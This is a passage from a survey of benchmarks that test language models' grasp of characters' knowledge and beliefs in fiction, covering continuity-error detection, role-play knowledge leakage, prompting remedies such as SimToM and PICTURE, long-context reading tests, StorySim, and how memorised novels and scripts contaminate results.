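Yang and colleagues adapted the error task from a broader test of plot holes, FlawedFictions. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, concentrate on continuity errors, which they define in terms of what is true in the world of the story. A statement φ is a continuity error if

everything else that is true in the story ⟹ not φ

The arrow means "implies". "Everything else" includes what readers take for granted, such as that the dead don't usually answer letters.

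To create such errors, GPT-4o divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It keeps only the moderately important ones, because contradicting a trivial fact would not affect the story and contradicting a central one would make it incoherent. GPT-4-turbo then rewrites the story as if one of these facts were false, and a program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third. For example, if a tale opens with a blind miller, the rewritten version makes him able to see, so in the combined story the blind miller later admires the princess's dress.

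GPT-4o then checks five times whether the changed lines contradict the beginning, and the story passes if at least four checks find a contradiction. At least three people also judge each story, and the majority decides. They accepted about 70% of the stories. The benchmark has 207 altered stories and 207 originals, mostly old tales and legends, averaging 731 words.

The model must say whether a story contains an error and, if so, identify the faulty sentences and the earlier ones they contradict. It gets credit for location if it names at least one correct sentence of each kind, so shortening a quotation doesn't lower this score, though it does lower the overlap score. Nine English students reached 76% accuracy and a location score of 0.68. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nearly matched them at 76% and 0.67, while GPT-4o scored 64% and 0.58. Labeling every story error-free would score 50% and 0.50.

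On a second set of stories, averaging about 2,700 words, OpenAI's o1 was the best model of 2025. It scored 61% and 0.53, hardly better than it would have done by calling every story sound.

*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025), which trains and tests other models on FlawedFictions, describes it as covering theory of mind, among other abilities. But the contradicted fact doesn't have to concern anyone's mind, and a reader can catch the blind miller without thinking about what he believes. Theory of mind matters more for avoiding false alarms. Ahuja and colleagues found that models often reported a plot hole when a character was merely bluffing or pretending to be nice. People seldom made this mistake and more often overlooked a detail. Yang and colleagues made theory of mind more relevant to catching errors by using only errors in which a character knows something they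 couldn't know.

The earlier work also casts some doubt on the sound stories of Yang and colleagues, which are summaries that a model wrote and their assistants checked for errors. Ahuja and colleagues had models summarise 200 fairy tales, then ran their best error detector on the originals and the summaries. It reported errors in 31% of the originals and at least 45% of the summaries, although it is wrong about a quarter of the time. In one of Yang and colleagues' sound stories, Jason marries and "did not see or speak to Ellie again", but thirty years later she phones him and they have dinner. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reported this as a contradiction. Yang and colleagues call that too strict, because they take the sentence to cover only the years after the wedding, but a careful human reader might also object to it.

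### Playing a character who doesn't know

Another way to test the same ability is to have the model speak as the character and see whether it gives anything away. Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *TimeChara*, had models play 14 characters from four series of novels, including *Harry Potter* and *The Hunger Games*, each at a fixed moment in the story. The 10,895 questions are of four types:

- **Future.** An interviewer asks Harry, in his first year at school, who his wife is.
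- **Absence.** The interviewer asks Hermione whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak at Christmas. She wasn't there.
- **Presence.** Ron gets the same question. He was there and should say so.
- **General past.** The interviewer asks Harry, in his second year, who Dobby is. Some questions of this type contain a mistake that the character should correct, such as how Harry came to join Slytherin.

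A model that always denies knowing anything will fail the questions for Ron, so they provide a control that the next-action task lacks.

GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer as right or wrong, using a note on what the character should know. On a sample of 600 questions, GPT-4o scored 90% on presence questions, 74% on absence questions and only 46% on future questions, even though it was told not to mention later events. With ordinary prompting, no model scored above 51% on the future questions.

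These results are for models from 2023 and 2024. The scores on Yang and colleagues' two tasks also seem to stop at GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the best evidence about newer models comes from another test of role-play. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) takes its title from psychologists' term for the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when thinking about someone who knows less.

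In one of Zhang's scenes, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror that somebody has hidden in a warehouse. The character standing nearby speaks no Spanish, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model receives the Spanish sentence, along with a record of the languages the character knows. Every scene has a twin in which only the hidden object and its place are different. This allows Zhang to correct for lucky guesses:

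Net use = share of replies that mention the scene's own secret − share that mention the twin's secret

A model that guesses will name the two secrets about equally often and score around zero. In control scenes, the character does understand the speech and should pass it on.

Most of the leading models did well. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 had a net use of at most 1 point, and Claude Opus 5.5 at most 5.4 points, while all four passed on permitted information about 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, however, reached 35.8 points in one condition. Eleven smaller open-weight models averaged 66.7 points for speech in a foreign language and 72.2 points for speech the character couldn't hear. One character complained of not understanding a word and then mentioned the parking lot. Yet when Zhang asked these smaller models directly, most of them stated correctly what the character could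 perceive.

*CHARM* (2026) separates the same two steps for historical figures. It first asks whether the character has heard of something modern, then asks a factual question about it without mentioning that the character could not know about it.

The good results also depend on presentation. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net use for unheard speech rose from 0 to 21 points when Zhang changed the instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene data and the wording of the question all at once. These scenes also include an explicit record of what the character can hear or understand. There is no such record for Mark, so a model has to infer that he can't see into the brush. Zhang's results don't show that GPT-6 Sol can do that, though it may well be able to.

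Zhang also had the smaller models write the character's reply as the author of the scene instead of playing the character. The models gave away nearly as much as authors, 76 to 81 points compared with 82 to 87 when playing the character. Zhang suggests that models have learned from fiction to continue a scene using everything on the page, which would also explain why a model might send Mark to the phone.

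### Hiding what the character missed

One way to keep a model from using facts that a character lacks is to remove them from the story. SimToM, a method from 2024, uses two prompts. The first has the model rewrite the story to include only the events the character knows about, and the second has it answer the question from that shortened version. Without the sentence about the injured person, Mark would have no reason to call 911.

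Removing what a character doesn't know from a story works only if the model removes the right sentences. *PICTURE* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) gives an example in which a baker named Amaury takes a jar of raisins from the pantry. His assistant accidentally swaps it for a jar of sultanas, and the last sentence says that Amaury does not notice. GPT-3.5 kept the swap and deleted the last sentence, the only one that showed Amaury's ignorance. It then answered that he believed the jar contained sultanas. In 50 template stories from ToMi, GPT-3.5 kept something the character didn't know in 18% of cases and removed something the character did know in 30%.

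Hiding information works much better when the choice of what to hide is based on something more reliable than the model's own judgment. In a second set of scenes, which also included private messages and unseen actions, Zhang used the record of what each character could perceive to replace hidden events with whatever the character could still observe, such as that Alex "appears to put something away". The smaller models' net use fell from 60.7 points to zero, and they still passed on permitted information. When the models did the filtering themselves, they often removed permitted information too, and the share of permitted private messages they used fell by 41.2 points.

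Ahn and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo passages from the novels to consult, but only from before the character's moment in the story. Its score on questions about later events rose only from 46.5% to 50%, presumably because the model had already learned how the books end and could still use that when the later passages were left out of the prompt.

### Stating what the character doesn't know

The opposite remedy leaves the story intact and states what the character doesn't know. Ahn and colleagues had a model work out when the event in a question takes place. If the event lay in the character's future, they added a note saying so to the role-playing model's instructions. GPT-4o's score on future questions rose from 46% to 94.5%. The model had already been told in general not to mention later events, so the improvement came from the specific note. A similar note for events the character had missed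 raised the absence score from 74% to 84%, but the presence score fell from 90% to 83% because the notes were sometimes wrong.

Jeon and Lee first tried the idea by adding a phrase such as "Liam does not know that" to every event a character had missed. Models did much better on false-belief questions and no worse on true-belief questions. But these phrases came from labels in the dataset, so the models didn't have to work out who had missed what. PICTURE instead uses one prompt to have the model infer, step by step, what the character does and doesn't know, and a second prompt to get the answer.

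Jeon and Lee compared PICTURE with SimToM and other methods on ToMi, on BigToM, whose short stories read more naturally, and on FANToM, which consists of conversations that people leave and rejoin. These are the scores of two models on the false-belief questions:

| Model and method | BigToM | ToMi | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 88.6% | 80.2% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, SimToM | 91.5% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
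| GPT-4o, PICTURE | 96.5% | 90.5% | 91.5% |
| Gemma 3-12B, question only | 75.8% | 56.7% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 3-12B, SimToM | 67.8% | 75.9% | 60.6% |
| Gemma 3-12B, PICTURE | 93.1% | 86.3% | 62.8% |

PICTURE scored an average of 7.3 points more than the best competing method across the four models in Jeon and Lee's main comparison. Part of its advantage over SimToM comes from letting the model reason before it answers, which the standard version of SimToM doesn't do. When Jeon and Lee added step-by-step reasoning to SimToM, GPT-3.5's score on FANToM rose from 27.0% to 52.8%, not far below PICTURE's 58.1%. On BigToM, the same change raised its score only from 70.4% to 74.2%, while PICTURE reached 86.0%, so explicitly stating what the character doesn't know probably helped there.

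Stories like Amaury's already mention that the character hasn't noticed something, so PICTURE may help mainly by getting the model to repeat this. Jeon and Lee did not try the method on stories like Mark's, which leave this out. The closest evidence is that the hint to focus on characters' knowledge raised scores on those stories by 14.8 points. Stating the limit on a character's knowledge isn't always enough. When Zhang added a sentence saying the character didn't speak the language, the smaller models' net use fell by 32.7 points, but six of the eleven stayed between 39 and 69 points.

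The two remedies differ as tests of theory of mind. Jeon and Lee compare hiding to cheating on the Stroop test, in which people see the word "blue" in red ink and have to name the ink colour. The task is hard because the word interferes, and changing the word to "red" first would make it easy. Similarly, a model that never sees the injured person has nothing to ignore. With PICTURE, the model still sees the fact and has to keep it out of its answer.

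The model can still get the character's knowledge wrong. Jeon and Lee examined 50 ToMi questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong with PICTURE. In 80% of them, it misjudged what the character knew, for instance by confusing the order in which people left the room and objects moved. In the rest, it skipped a necessary step, often on second-order questions. To answer a second-order question, such as where Anne thinks Sally will look, the model has to work out what Anne knows about what Sally saw, but PICTURE has it consider only one character's knowledge.

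## How much of the story the model is given

Anyone who builds a test from a novel has to decide how much of it to show the model. A reader who sees only the dinner scene in *Father Goriot* can tell that Vautrin is scheming. The next few pages show that he drugged the wine, but only the chapters about the duel explain why.

A question about a short passage mostly tests what a reader can infer from a few actions and a general knowledge of people. If the reader also has the surrounding pages, the question tests whether they can connect events as well. If they have the whole book, they have to find or remember the few relevant pages among several hundred, and a wrong answer may only mean that they missed one. A model may already have learned the missing parts of a famous book in training, so even a question about the shortest passage can become a test of memory.

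Researchers disagree about how long the passages should be. Yang and colleagues found CharToM-QA's passages too long, while *EvolvTrip* describes the same benchmark as "brief vignettes with limited character history". LitCharToM adds summaries of earlier parts of the story, but these did not consistently raise models' scores.

At the other extreme, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) gave models entire novels. Each pair consists of a true and a false claim about a book, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing scores 25%. Readers of the books found the task easy. GPT-4o, the best of the ten models, scored 55.8%, and no open-weight model did better than guessing. Models did much better on claims they could check against a single sentence than on claims that required reasoning about the whole book. Even when they judged a claim correctly, their explanations were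 often wrong.

### Readers and non-readers

CharToM-QA is one of the few benchmarks with evidence on how much the rest of the book helps people. Zhou and colleagues gave 150 multiple-choice questions from five of the novels to eight native Chinese speakers who had a doctorate or were working towards one. Each question went to one person who had read the book and one who had not. Every participant answered equal numbers of questions about books they had and hadn't read, so the two groups consist of the same people.

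The participants first answered with no surrounding text, so they probably saw only the words the original reader had underlined. They then received about 2,000 tokens (a few pages) of the story and could change their answer. Three models answered the same questions in Chinese, once with each amount of text.

| | No surrounding text | 2,000 tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 59.3% | 62.0% | +2.7 |
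| People who had not | 41.3% | 48.7% | +7.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.0% | 48.7% | −5.3 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 51.3% | 43.3% | −8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 47.3% | 42.0% | −5.3 |

With only 150 questions, some of these differences could be luck. If a person or model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For scores near 50% on 150 questions, the margin of error is about 8 points either way. For the difference between two such scores, it is about 11 points if the two sets of answers are treated as unrelated. Everyone answered the same questions, so the true margin may be somewhat smaller, but the small number of books and participants increases it.

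The readers outscored the non-readers by 18.0 points without surrounding text and by 13.3 points with it. With surrounding text, the readers also beat all three models by more than 11 points, though only just in the case of DeepSeek-R1. Without it, their leads over DeepSeek-R1 (5.3 points) and o1 (8.0 points) could be due to chance. Every difference between the non-readers and the models when both had the surrounding text could also be due to chance.

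None of the changes from the short to the long passage exceeds the 11-point margin. That margin is too strict here, because each row compares two sets of answers from the same source, but the readers' improvement of four questions also fails a less strict test. Even if no reader replaced a right answer with a wrong one, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight. The non-readers improved by eleven questions, which would be convincing if few of their answers changed from right to wrong, but Zhou and colleagues do not report how many did.

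The comparison with the models is also flawed, because the participants kept their first answer unless the new text gave them a reason to change it, whereas the models answered from scratch each time. A model that is unsure may pick a different option on a second attempt regardless of what it has read. A second chance to think about the question may also have helped the participants, even without the new text.

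GPT-4o's drop of 5.3 points is probably weak evidence about the effect of long passages in general. With the longer passage, its accuracy on all 1,035 questions rose from about 51.9% to 53.2% in Chinese and fell from about 54.5% to 52.8% in English. The safest conclusion is that a few more pages hardly changed its multiple-choice score.

### Direct and indirect questions

Zhou and colleagues put the gap between readers and non-readers at about 21 points. That is larger than either gap in the table, but it fits the scores on indirect questions. They call a question direct if the passage states the answer, in the same words or others, and indirect otherwise. They count 104 of the 150 questions as indirect.

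| Indirect questions only | No surrounding text | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People who had read the book | 54.8% | 60.6% |
| People who had not | 33.7% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.4% | 40.2% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 46.2% | 39.4% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 37.5% |

Subtracting these from the full results gives the scores on the 46 direct questions. With the longer passage, the readers answered 30 of them correctly and the non-readers 31, so knowing the book gave no advantage once people could see the answer on the page. On the indirect questions, the readers got 63 right and the non-readers 42. This gap is the study's best evidence that the rest of a novel matters, and it resembles the history dependence Sang and colleagues found in television scripts.

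GPT-4o and o1 each got only 24 of the direct questions right, although the answer was in the passage. With so few questions, the gap between them and the non-readers could be due to chance. But if the gap is real, the models also have trouble with questions that don't require background.

The readers may have used two kinds of background. TVShowGuess allows only earlier scenes as evidence, but Zhou and colleagues define their task as estimating

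*P*(*a* | *q*, *W*, *G*)

Here *a* is the answer, *q* the question, *W* the passage (they call it the plot window) and *G* the whole book, including what comes after the passage. They argue that people also understand each other in retrospect. That is true, but knowing the whole book lets readers simply remember a motive it reveals later. Separate scores for people who had read only up to the passage would show how much of the readers' lead comes from knowing what happens later.

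### Why more pages did not help the models

The researchers suggest two reasons why longer passages did not help the models, and leave testing these explanations to future work. Models may be poor at using one paragraph to understand another. Or they may answer mainly from what they remember of the novels and their reviews, in which case a few extra pages would give them no new information.

Several details support the second explanation. The instructions name the book and tell the model to rely on its "profound understanding of the story", so it can draw on its memory of the plot however short the passage is. Zhou and colleagues read 100 of DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning and found that 76 began by recalling the character's background or earlier events. Most of the other 24 were about emotions, which depend more on the immediate situation.

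But memory alone can't explain GPT-4o's score. People who had never read the books got 41.3% without surrounding text, so the questions, the options and ordinary knowledge of people must account for much of the score. GPT-4o scored only six points higher. If it had drawn on the novels from memory as well as the readers did, it should have scored closer to 59%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 54.0%, so it may have come nearer to doing this.

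The models' written answers show that they did use the passage. Across all the English questions, the share of GPT-4o's answers with a defect fell from about 67% to 57% as the passage grew. Nearly all the improvement came with the first 1,000 tokens. Over the same range, its coverage of the points in the reference answers rose only from about 38% to 40%. The text evidently helped GPT-4o avoid mistakes about details of the scene, but seldom helped it find the motive that the original reader had written about.

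This could be a failure to connect paragraphs, as the researchers suggest, or the extra paragraphs may not contain the necessary information. Two thousand tokens are well under 1% of *The Count of Monte Cristo*, and if a character's motive goes back to a betrayal three hundred pages earlier, the surrounding pages may not mention it. The non-readers' gain on indirect questions, from 35 right to 42, suggests that the extra text helped somewhat, but they still scored far below the readers. Testing which explanation is right would require giving models all of the preceding chapters, preferably from a book they had not seen in training.

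### Fiction.liveBench

Giving a model more text may provide useful evidence for answering a question, but it also makes the question harder because there is more to read. CharToM-QA changes the evidence and the length together, while Fiction.liveBench is meant to vary only the length.

The benchmark comes from Fiction.live, a website where writers share and discuss their stories. According to Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the scores, it has 36 questions about 30 stories. Each story comes in several versions, from the full original down to almost the shortest text that keeps the details needed to answer the question. A model answers the same questions at every length, and its score for each length is the average over the stories. Epoch AI says that the questions require theory of mind, an understanding of the order of events, and the ability to infer what the story only implies.

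Suppose a detective's assistant lies about where she spent the evening to protect her brother. The shortest version of the story might mention little besides the lie and the brother's debt. The full version might place the debt in chapter 2 and the lie in chapter 19, with three other suspects in between. A model that explains the lie in the short version but not the full one has shown that it can make the inference, so something about the longer text must have caused the failure.

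*100-LongBench* criticises most tests of long texts for not comparing a model's score on long texts with its own score on short ones. These tests don't separate skill at the task from the ability to handle length, so a strong model can score well on long texts even though length badly hurts its performance. Researchers can make this comparison for stories with Fiction.liveBench.

The following scores date from 2025. The technology news site The Decoder, in *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark*, reported that o3 scored 100% at 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 90.6%. In a later article, The Decoder compared o3 with a June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro:

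| Length | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 tokens | 100% | Small dip at 8,000 |
| 16,000 to 60,000 tokens | Dips at 16,000 and 60,000 | Recovers from the dip |
| 192,000 tokens | Sharp drop | Above 90% |

Both models scored almost perfectly on the short versions, so those versions could hardly show which model understood characters better. The models differed mainly on the long versions, which makes the benchmark more useful as a test of long reading than of theory of mind, and Epoch AI presents it that way. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well read 192,000 tokens without difficulty.

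With so few questions, small differences mean very little. Gemini's 90.6% doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 36, but it does match 29 out of 32, so some questions probably did not count at that length. If so, Gemini got only three wrong. A model that would answer 91% of such questions correctly in the long run has about a 5% chance of getting 32 in a row, so even o3's perfect score doesn't prove it was better than Gemini. Chance would also explain why o3 made mistakes at 16,000 and 60,000 tokens but had a perfect score again at 128,000, which would be odd if longer stories were steadily harder for it.

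The drop at 192,000 tokens is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may simply be due to a lack of room for reasoning. OpenAI's o3 can handle 200,000 tokens in total, including the chain of reasoning it writes before it answers, and a story of 192,000 tokens takes up nearly all of them.

Whoever shortens a story also does some of the interpretation for the reader. They keep the brother's debt because they have noticed that it explains the lie. A reader of the full version has to notice this without help, which may itself take theory of mind. A lower score on the full version could therefore reflect poor understanding of the characters as well as poor reading.

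Fiction.live keeps the set private, so nobody outside it can check how often this happens. This keeps the questions out of training data, though the stories may already be there if their writers posted them publicly. Other researchers also can't count how many questions are about a character's mind and how many are about the order of events, or look for mistakes in the answer key.

### Finding a fact and using it

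A model that fails on a long story may have overlooked something. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that can find the relevant facts still do worse in long texts. They took ordinary problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and put thousands of irrelevant tokens between the information and the question. They separately asked the model to repeat the information word for word.

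Llama 3.1-8B could perfectly repeat 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems when filler stretched them to 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. In another example, the filler was 25,000 blank spaces, and the model had to work out *x*3 from *x*1 = 100, *x*2 = *x*1 and *x*3 = *x*2 + 46. It correctly gave *x*2 as 100, then wrote that it could not answer because it didn't have the value of *x*2.

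The effect was less consistent in larger models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics but nothing on adding up variables, and Gemini gained 6 points on school mathematics. Claude 3.5 reportedly lost 68 points on general knowledge, but its results for adding variables are identical to its results for programming, so the table probably contains at least one mistake. None of the tasks involved theory of mind, but the experiment shows that even if a model can quote the sentence about the brother's debt, length could still be the reason it failed to explain the lie.

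### StorySim

A cleaner way to separate reading from social reasoning is to ask two questions about the same story, only one of which mentions a mental state. *Language Models Might Not Understand You* (Getachew and Saparov, 2025) introduces a program for this called StorySim. A revised version includes models from 2026.

Each story starts from a "storyboard", which they write as

*D* = (*C*, *φ*, *G*, *E*, *n*)

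*C* is the set of characters, *φ* the action they perform (usually entering a room), *G* a map of which places connect, *E* the events that must happen at set times, and *n* the total number of events. The program fills in everything else at random without disturbing the fixed events. Most stories have 100 events, such as "Alice enters room_2."

In a typical first-order story, Bob and Alice meet in room 3. Alice leaves for room 1, and under the instructions, people in the same room see where anyone who leaves is going. Later, while Bob is elsewhere, Alice moves to room 5. The correct answer to "Where does Bob think Alice is?" is room 1. Twelve students with no experience of the task got 96% of such questions right.

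For the main comparison, Getachew and Saparov used second-order stories with a third character, Charlie. They asked models one of these questions about each of 100 stories:

- **Belief.** Where does Bob think Charlie thinks Alice is?
- **Tracking.** When Bob and Charlie were in the same room as Alice, where did Alice go?

The correct room is the same for both. In a third version, an unnamed person moves objects around instead, to check whether it matters that the story is about people. This change made almost no difference for most of the models.

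All of the models did worse on the belief question. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 were only nine points apart on it, although two years separate them. Getachew and Saparov conclude that the ability to track events sets an upper limit on theory of mind. They support this with a measure that they call the ToM Advantage:

stories with only the belief question right − stories with only the tracking question right

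Every model had a lower belief score than tracking score, but this difference cannot show that one ability limits the other. GPT-5.4's individual answers count against a strict limit, because it answered the belief question correctly for 10 of the 19 stories where it got the tracking question wrong.

Besides mentioning a mind, the belief question also requires more searching. The tracking question tells the model which event to look for, Alice's departure when all three were together. For the belief question, the model has to realise that this event is the one that matters and find it among 100 others. The gap between the scores therefore partly reflects the difficulty of searching. A fairer tracking question would ask which moves Bob and Charlie both saw Alice make, and in what order.

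The wrong answers show how much of the models' difficulty arose before any reasoning about beliefs. In a separate experiment, Getachew and Saparov varied the number of events between the last move Bob sees and the move he misses. They expected models to name Alice's latest location, as a small child would in the Sally-Anne test, but found no significant evidence of this. The wrong room that models named most often was the one where the characters had first met.

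In many other failures, the model did not name a room. GPT-4's most common error was to reply that there was not enough information, even though the instructions said there was. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reach its length limit before answering. In one published example, it lists the characters' movements, treats one of them as a typing error, starts again and is still listing when the output ends. The benchmark counts this as a wrong answer about Bob's beliefs, although the output ended before it addressed what Bob believed.

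Shorter stories avoid most of this. Getachew and Saparov gave GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 stories with only five events. Both models scored 100% on an exact copy of the Sally-Anne test, but on random first-order stories of the same length, DeepSeek-R1 scored 87% and GPT-4 scored 75%. Length can't explain those errors, so they are better evidence of trouble with beliefs than a wrong answer after 100 events.

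## Remembering the text instead of reasoning about it

A language model has memorised a text when it retains the text, or facts about it, from training, which lets it answer questions without using the passage it is given. A model that correctly explains Mr. Bennet's sarcasm may be remembering rather than reasoning, because *Pride and Prejudice* and study guides that explain its characters are all over the web. StorySim avoids this problem by using random stories, but benchmarks that use published novels and scripts can't.

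Researchers often use "memorisation" for both recall of a work's text and knowledge of facts about it. A model that recalls a scene from *Friends* word for word, including who says each line, can answer a speaker-guessing question without reasoning about the scene. If it has learned only what any regular viewer knows, such as that Ross is divorced and has a son called Ben, it still has to connect those facts to the scene. Many speaker-guessing questions require this kind of background knowledge.

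### How fiction gets into a model

Developers collect training text from the web and from large sets of digitised books. OpenAI has not disclosed what text its models were trained on, so *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Soni and colleagues, 2023) tried to infer which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorised. The study used 571 works of English-language fiction published between 1749 and 2020.

Researchers took ten strings of ten words from each book and counted how many web pages contained them. The strings from the first Harry Potter novel had an average of 3,074 Google results, those from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* 2,590, and those from *A Game of Thrones* 41. Sentences from the copyrighted books turned up on archive.org, in quotations on Goodreads, and in study notes on Quizlet and LitCharts. A model can therefore learn much of a popular novel from fragments, even if it was never trained on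 the whole book. Study notes also explain why characters act as they do, so a model may already have seen the answer to a question about a character's motive.

A training dataset can also contain whole novels that don't fit its description. The early language model BERT was trained partly on BookCorpus, which its creators described as free books by unpublished authors. Chang and colleagues found *Fifty Shades of Grey*, *Outlander* and *The Lost Symbol* in it.

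### Filling in a missing name

Chang and colleagues tested what a model remembers with a task they call name cloze. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that each contain one person's name and no other names, hid the name, and asked the model to supply it. In one passage, a man and his family go to the farm after heavy rain with baskets of seed-yams, hoes and machetes. GPT-4 correctly answered Okonkwo, the hero of Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*.

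A book's score is the share of 100 such passages that the model gets right. Always answering "Mary", the most common name in the set, would score 0.6%. One of the researchers tried the task using only the passages and got none right.

GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel, 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*, 61% on *Oliver Twist* and 59% on *The Hound of the Baskervilles*. Benchmark builders have used all five books. GPT-4 was far less familiar with most fiction, averaging 24% on novels from before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, 3% on bestsellers, and 2% on novels by Black authors and on English-language fiction from outside Britain and the United States.

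Books with more copies on the web also had higher scores. The rank correlation between GPT-4's score and the number of Google results was 0.74 for works published before 1928 and 0.37 for later works, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Chang and colleagues suspect that popularity explains both the number of copies and the scores, because a widely read book is likely to appear in sources that a search engine doesn't index.

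A model can answer a name cloze question correctly without remembering the sentence, although Chang and colleagues describe it as a test of exact memorisation. Someone who knows only that *Things Fall Apart* is about a Nigerian yam farmer called Okonkwo could fill that gap without having opened the book. In *Alice*, the missing name is presumably Alice nearly every time. Extraction is a stricter test, in which the tester supplies the start of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Other researchers had already found that models could reproduce some popular works, and Chang and colleagues left later studies to establish the full extent of this. They point out that familiarity alone is enough to contaminate a test.

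Familiarity with a book helped GPT-4 much more in dating its publication than in estimating how much time passes in a passage. Chang and colleagues tested both with 250-word passages. GPT-4's publication dates were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of the books it knew best and 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. A model that recognises *Emma* can recall when it was published. It is less likely to have memorised how much time passes in a passage, which reference works don't record. On that task, GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with human estimates for the best-known tenth and 0.27 for the least-known. That difference could be chance, and it almost disappeared when they compared the best-known and least-known fifths (0.47 and 0.46).

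Questions about characters probably fall between these two tasks. Hundreds of websites explain why King Lear rejects Cordelia, which is practically a fact about the play, but few discuss why a lodger in *Father Goriot* fills his neighbours' glasses first.

### Naming the source

Jiang and Ferraro (2026) used a simpler check, source identification. They gave three models passages from 40 novels, films and television series and asked which work each came from. They repeated the test after replacing the characters' names with labels, other English names or Chinese names. For example, Sheldon and Amy became P0 and P1, Andrew and Sally, or Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang.

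| Names in the passage | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 94% | 96% |
| Labels | 56% | 22% | 48% |
| New English names | 56% | 52% | 58% |
| Chinese names | 40% | 24% | 32% |

They take the scores in the first row as evidence that the models remember the scripts word for word. But the speakers in their example passage are Penny, Amy, Sheldon and Leonard. Anyone who has heard of *The Big Bang Theory* could identify it from those names, so the first row mostly shows that the models know the casts.

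The last row is more informative, because a model that names the right series without its main characters' names must have recognised something else. Jiang and Ferraro kept the names of the many minor characters. In *Memorization Over Reasoning?* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024), the first version of the study, GPT-4o also had to explain its answers. It mentioned characters' names in 84% of its explanations, the content of the dialogue in 66%, and the setting and the style of humour in 46% each.

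The amount of text mattered too. With the original names, GPT-4o needed only 25 words to identify 96% of the sources. With new names, it identified 26% from 25 words and 74% from the whole passage, which averaged about 300 words. It is unclear why the 74% is so much higher than the later study's 40% for Chinese names. Jiang and Ferraro collected 200 passages, but every percentage in the table is an even whole number, which suggests that the results come from only 50.

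### What GPT-4 knew about the films

Besides renaming the characters in ToM-in-AMC, Yu and colleagues ran several checks of how much GPT-4 remembered about the films. In the first, they gave GPT-4 a masked scene and the characters' real names as options, without any earlier scenes or descriptions. The table compares the result of this check with their other results.

| What GPT-4 received besides the masked scene | Names in the options | Score |
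|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Real | 69.2% |
| Notes it wrote from scripts with new names (ToMPro) | New | 68.2% |
| Twenty earlier scenes with the answers | New | 67.8% |
| Character summaries it wrote from memory | New | 67.4% |
| Notes it wrote from unaltered scripts | New | 70.7% |

GPT-4 did as well with the real names and no background as it did with new names and at least three fifths of the film. Yu and colleagues conclude that it had seen a great deal about these films in training. That seems right, but part of the 69.2% must come from clues in the scenes, such as a "she" that identifies the only woman. They do not report the same check with new names, which would have shown how large that part is.

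Even with the real names, GPT-4 still scored about 19 points below the human raters, who had never seen the films. A model that could recite the scripts would have got almost everything right. GPT-4 more likely knew who the characters were and roughly what happened to them, but often couldn't tell which of them would say a particular line.

For the character summaries, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 only a character's name and the film's title and asked for a paragraph describing the character's personality. They then changed the names and used these paragraphs in place of ToMPro's notes. They liken this to cheating, because GPT-4 may know how the film ends, and suggest that the result could serve as an upper limit for methods that describe characters. ToMPro with its own notes nevertheless scored slightly higher. A personality description leaves out the character's recent actions, which also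 help to identify a speaker.

The last row shows a test of whether memory helped GPT-4 write better notes. When it wrote them from scripts with the real names, its score rose by 2.5 points, or about 14 of the 569 speakers if the sample was the same. Yu and colleagues infer that memorisation has little influence on the notes. The margin of error is about 4 points for each score, so the gain could also be due to chance.

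The new names may not have hidden the films. In the altered script of *The Matrix*, Neo is called Jordan, Trinity is Mary, Morpheus is Alex and Tank is Taylor. But the scene with the captive still mentions Zion, an agent and the body of a man called Cypher. GPT-4 could have recognised *The Matrix* from either version, so the small difference between the two sets of notes doesn't show that GPT-4 relied little on recall.

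However, GPT-4 could not have answered just by recognising the film. It might recall that Tank explains how the enemy breaks into a captive's mind, but "Tank" was not among the options, so it also had to work out from the earlier scenes that Taylor is Tank. New names are useful mainly because they break the link between a remembered character and an answer, though the model may still recall the story.

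### Six benchmarks with new names

Jiang and Ferraro tried the same remedy on six benchmarks. They replaced the main characters' names with Chinese ones, ran every test three times, and compared each model's scores before and after the change.

| Benchmark and task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3-70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVShowGuess: name the masked speakers | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
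| MovieCoref: group the words that refer to the same person | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| FriendsQA: find the answer to a question in a scene | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
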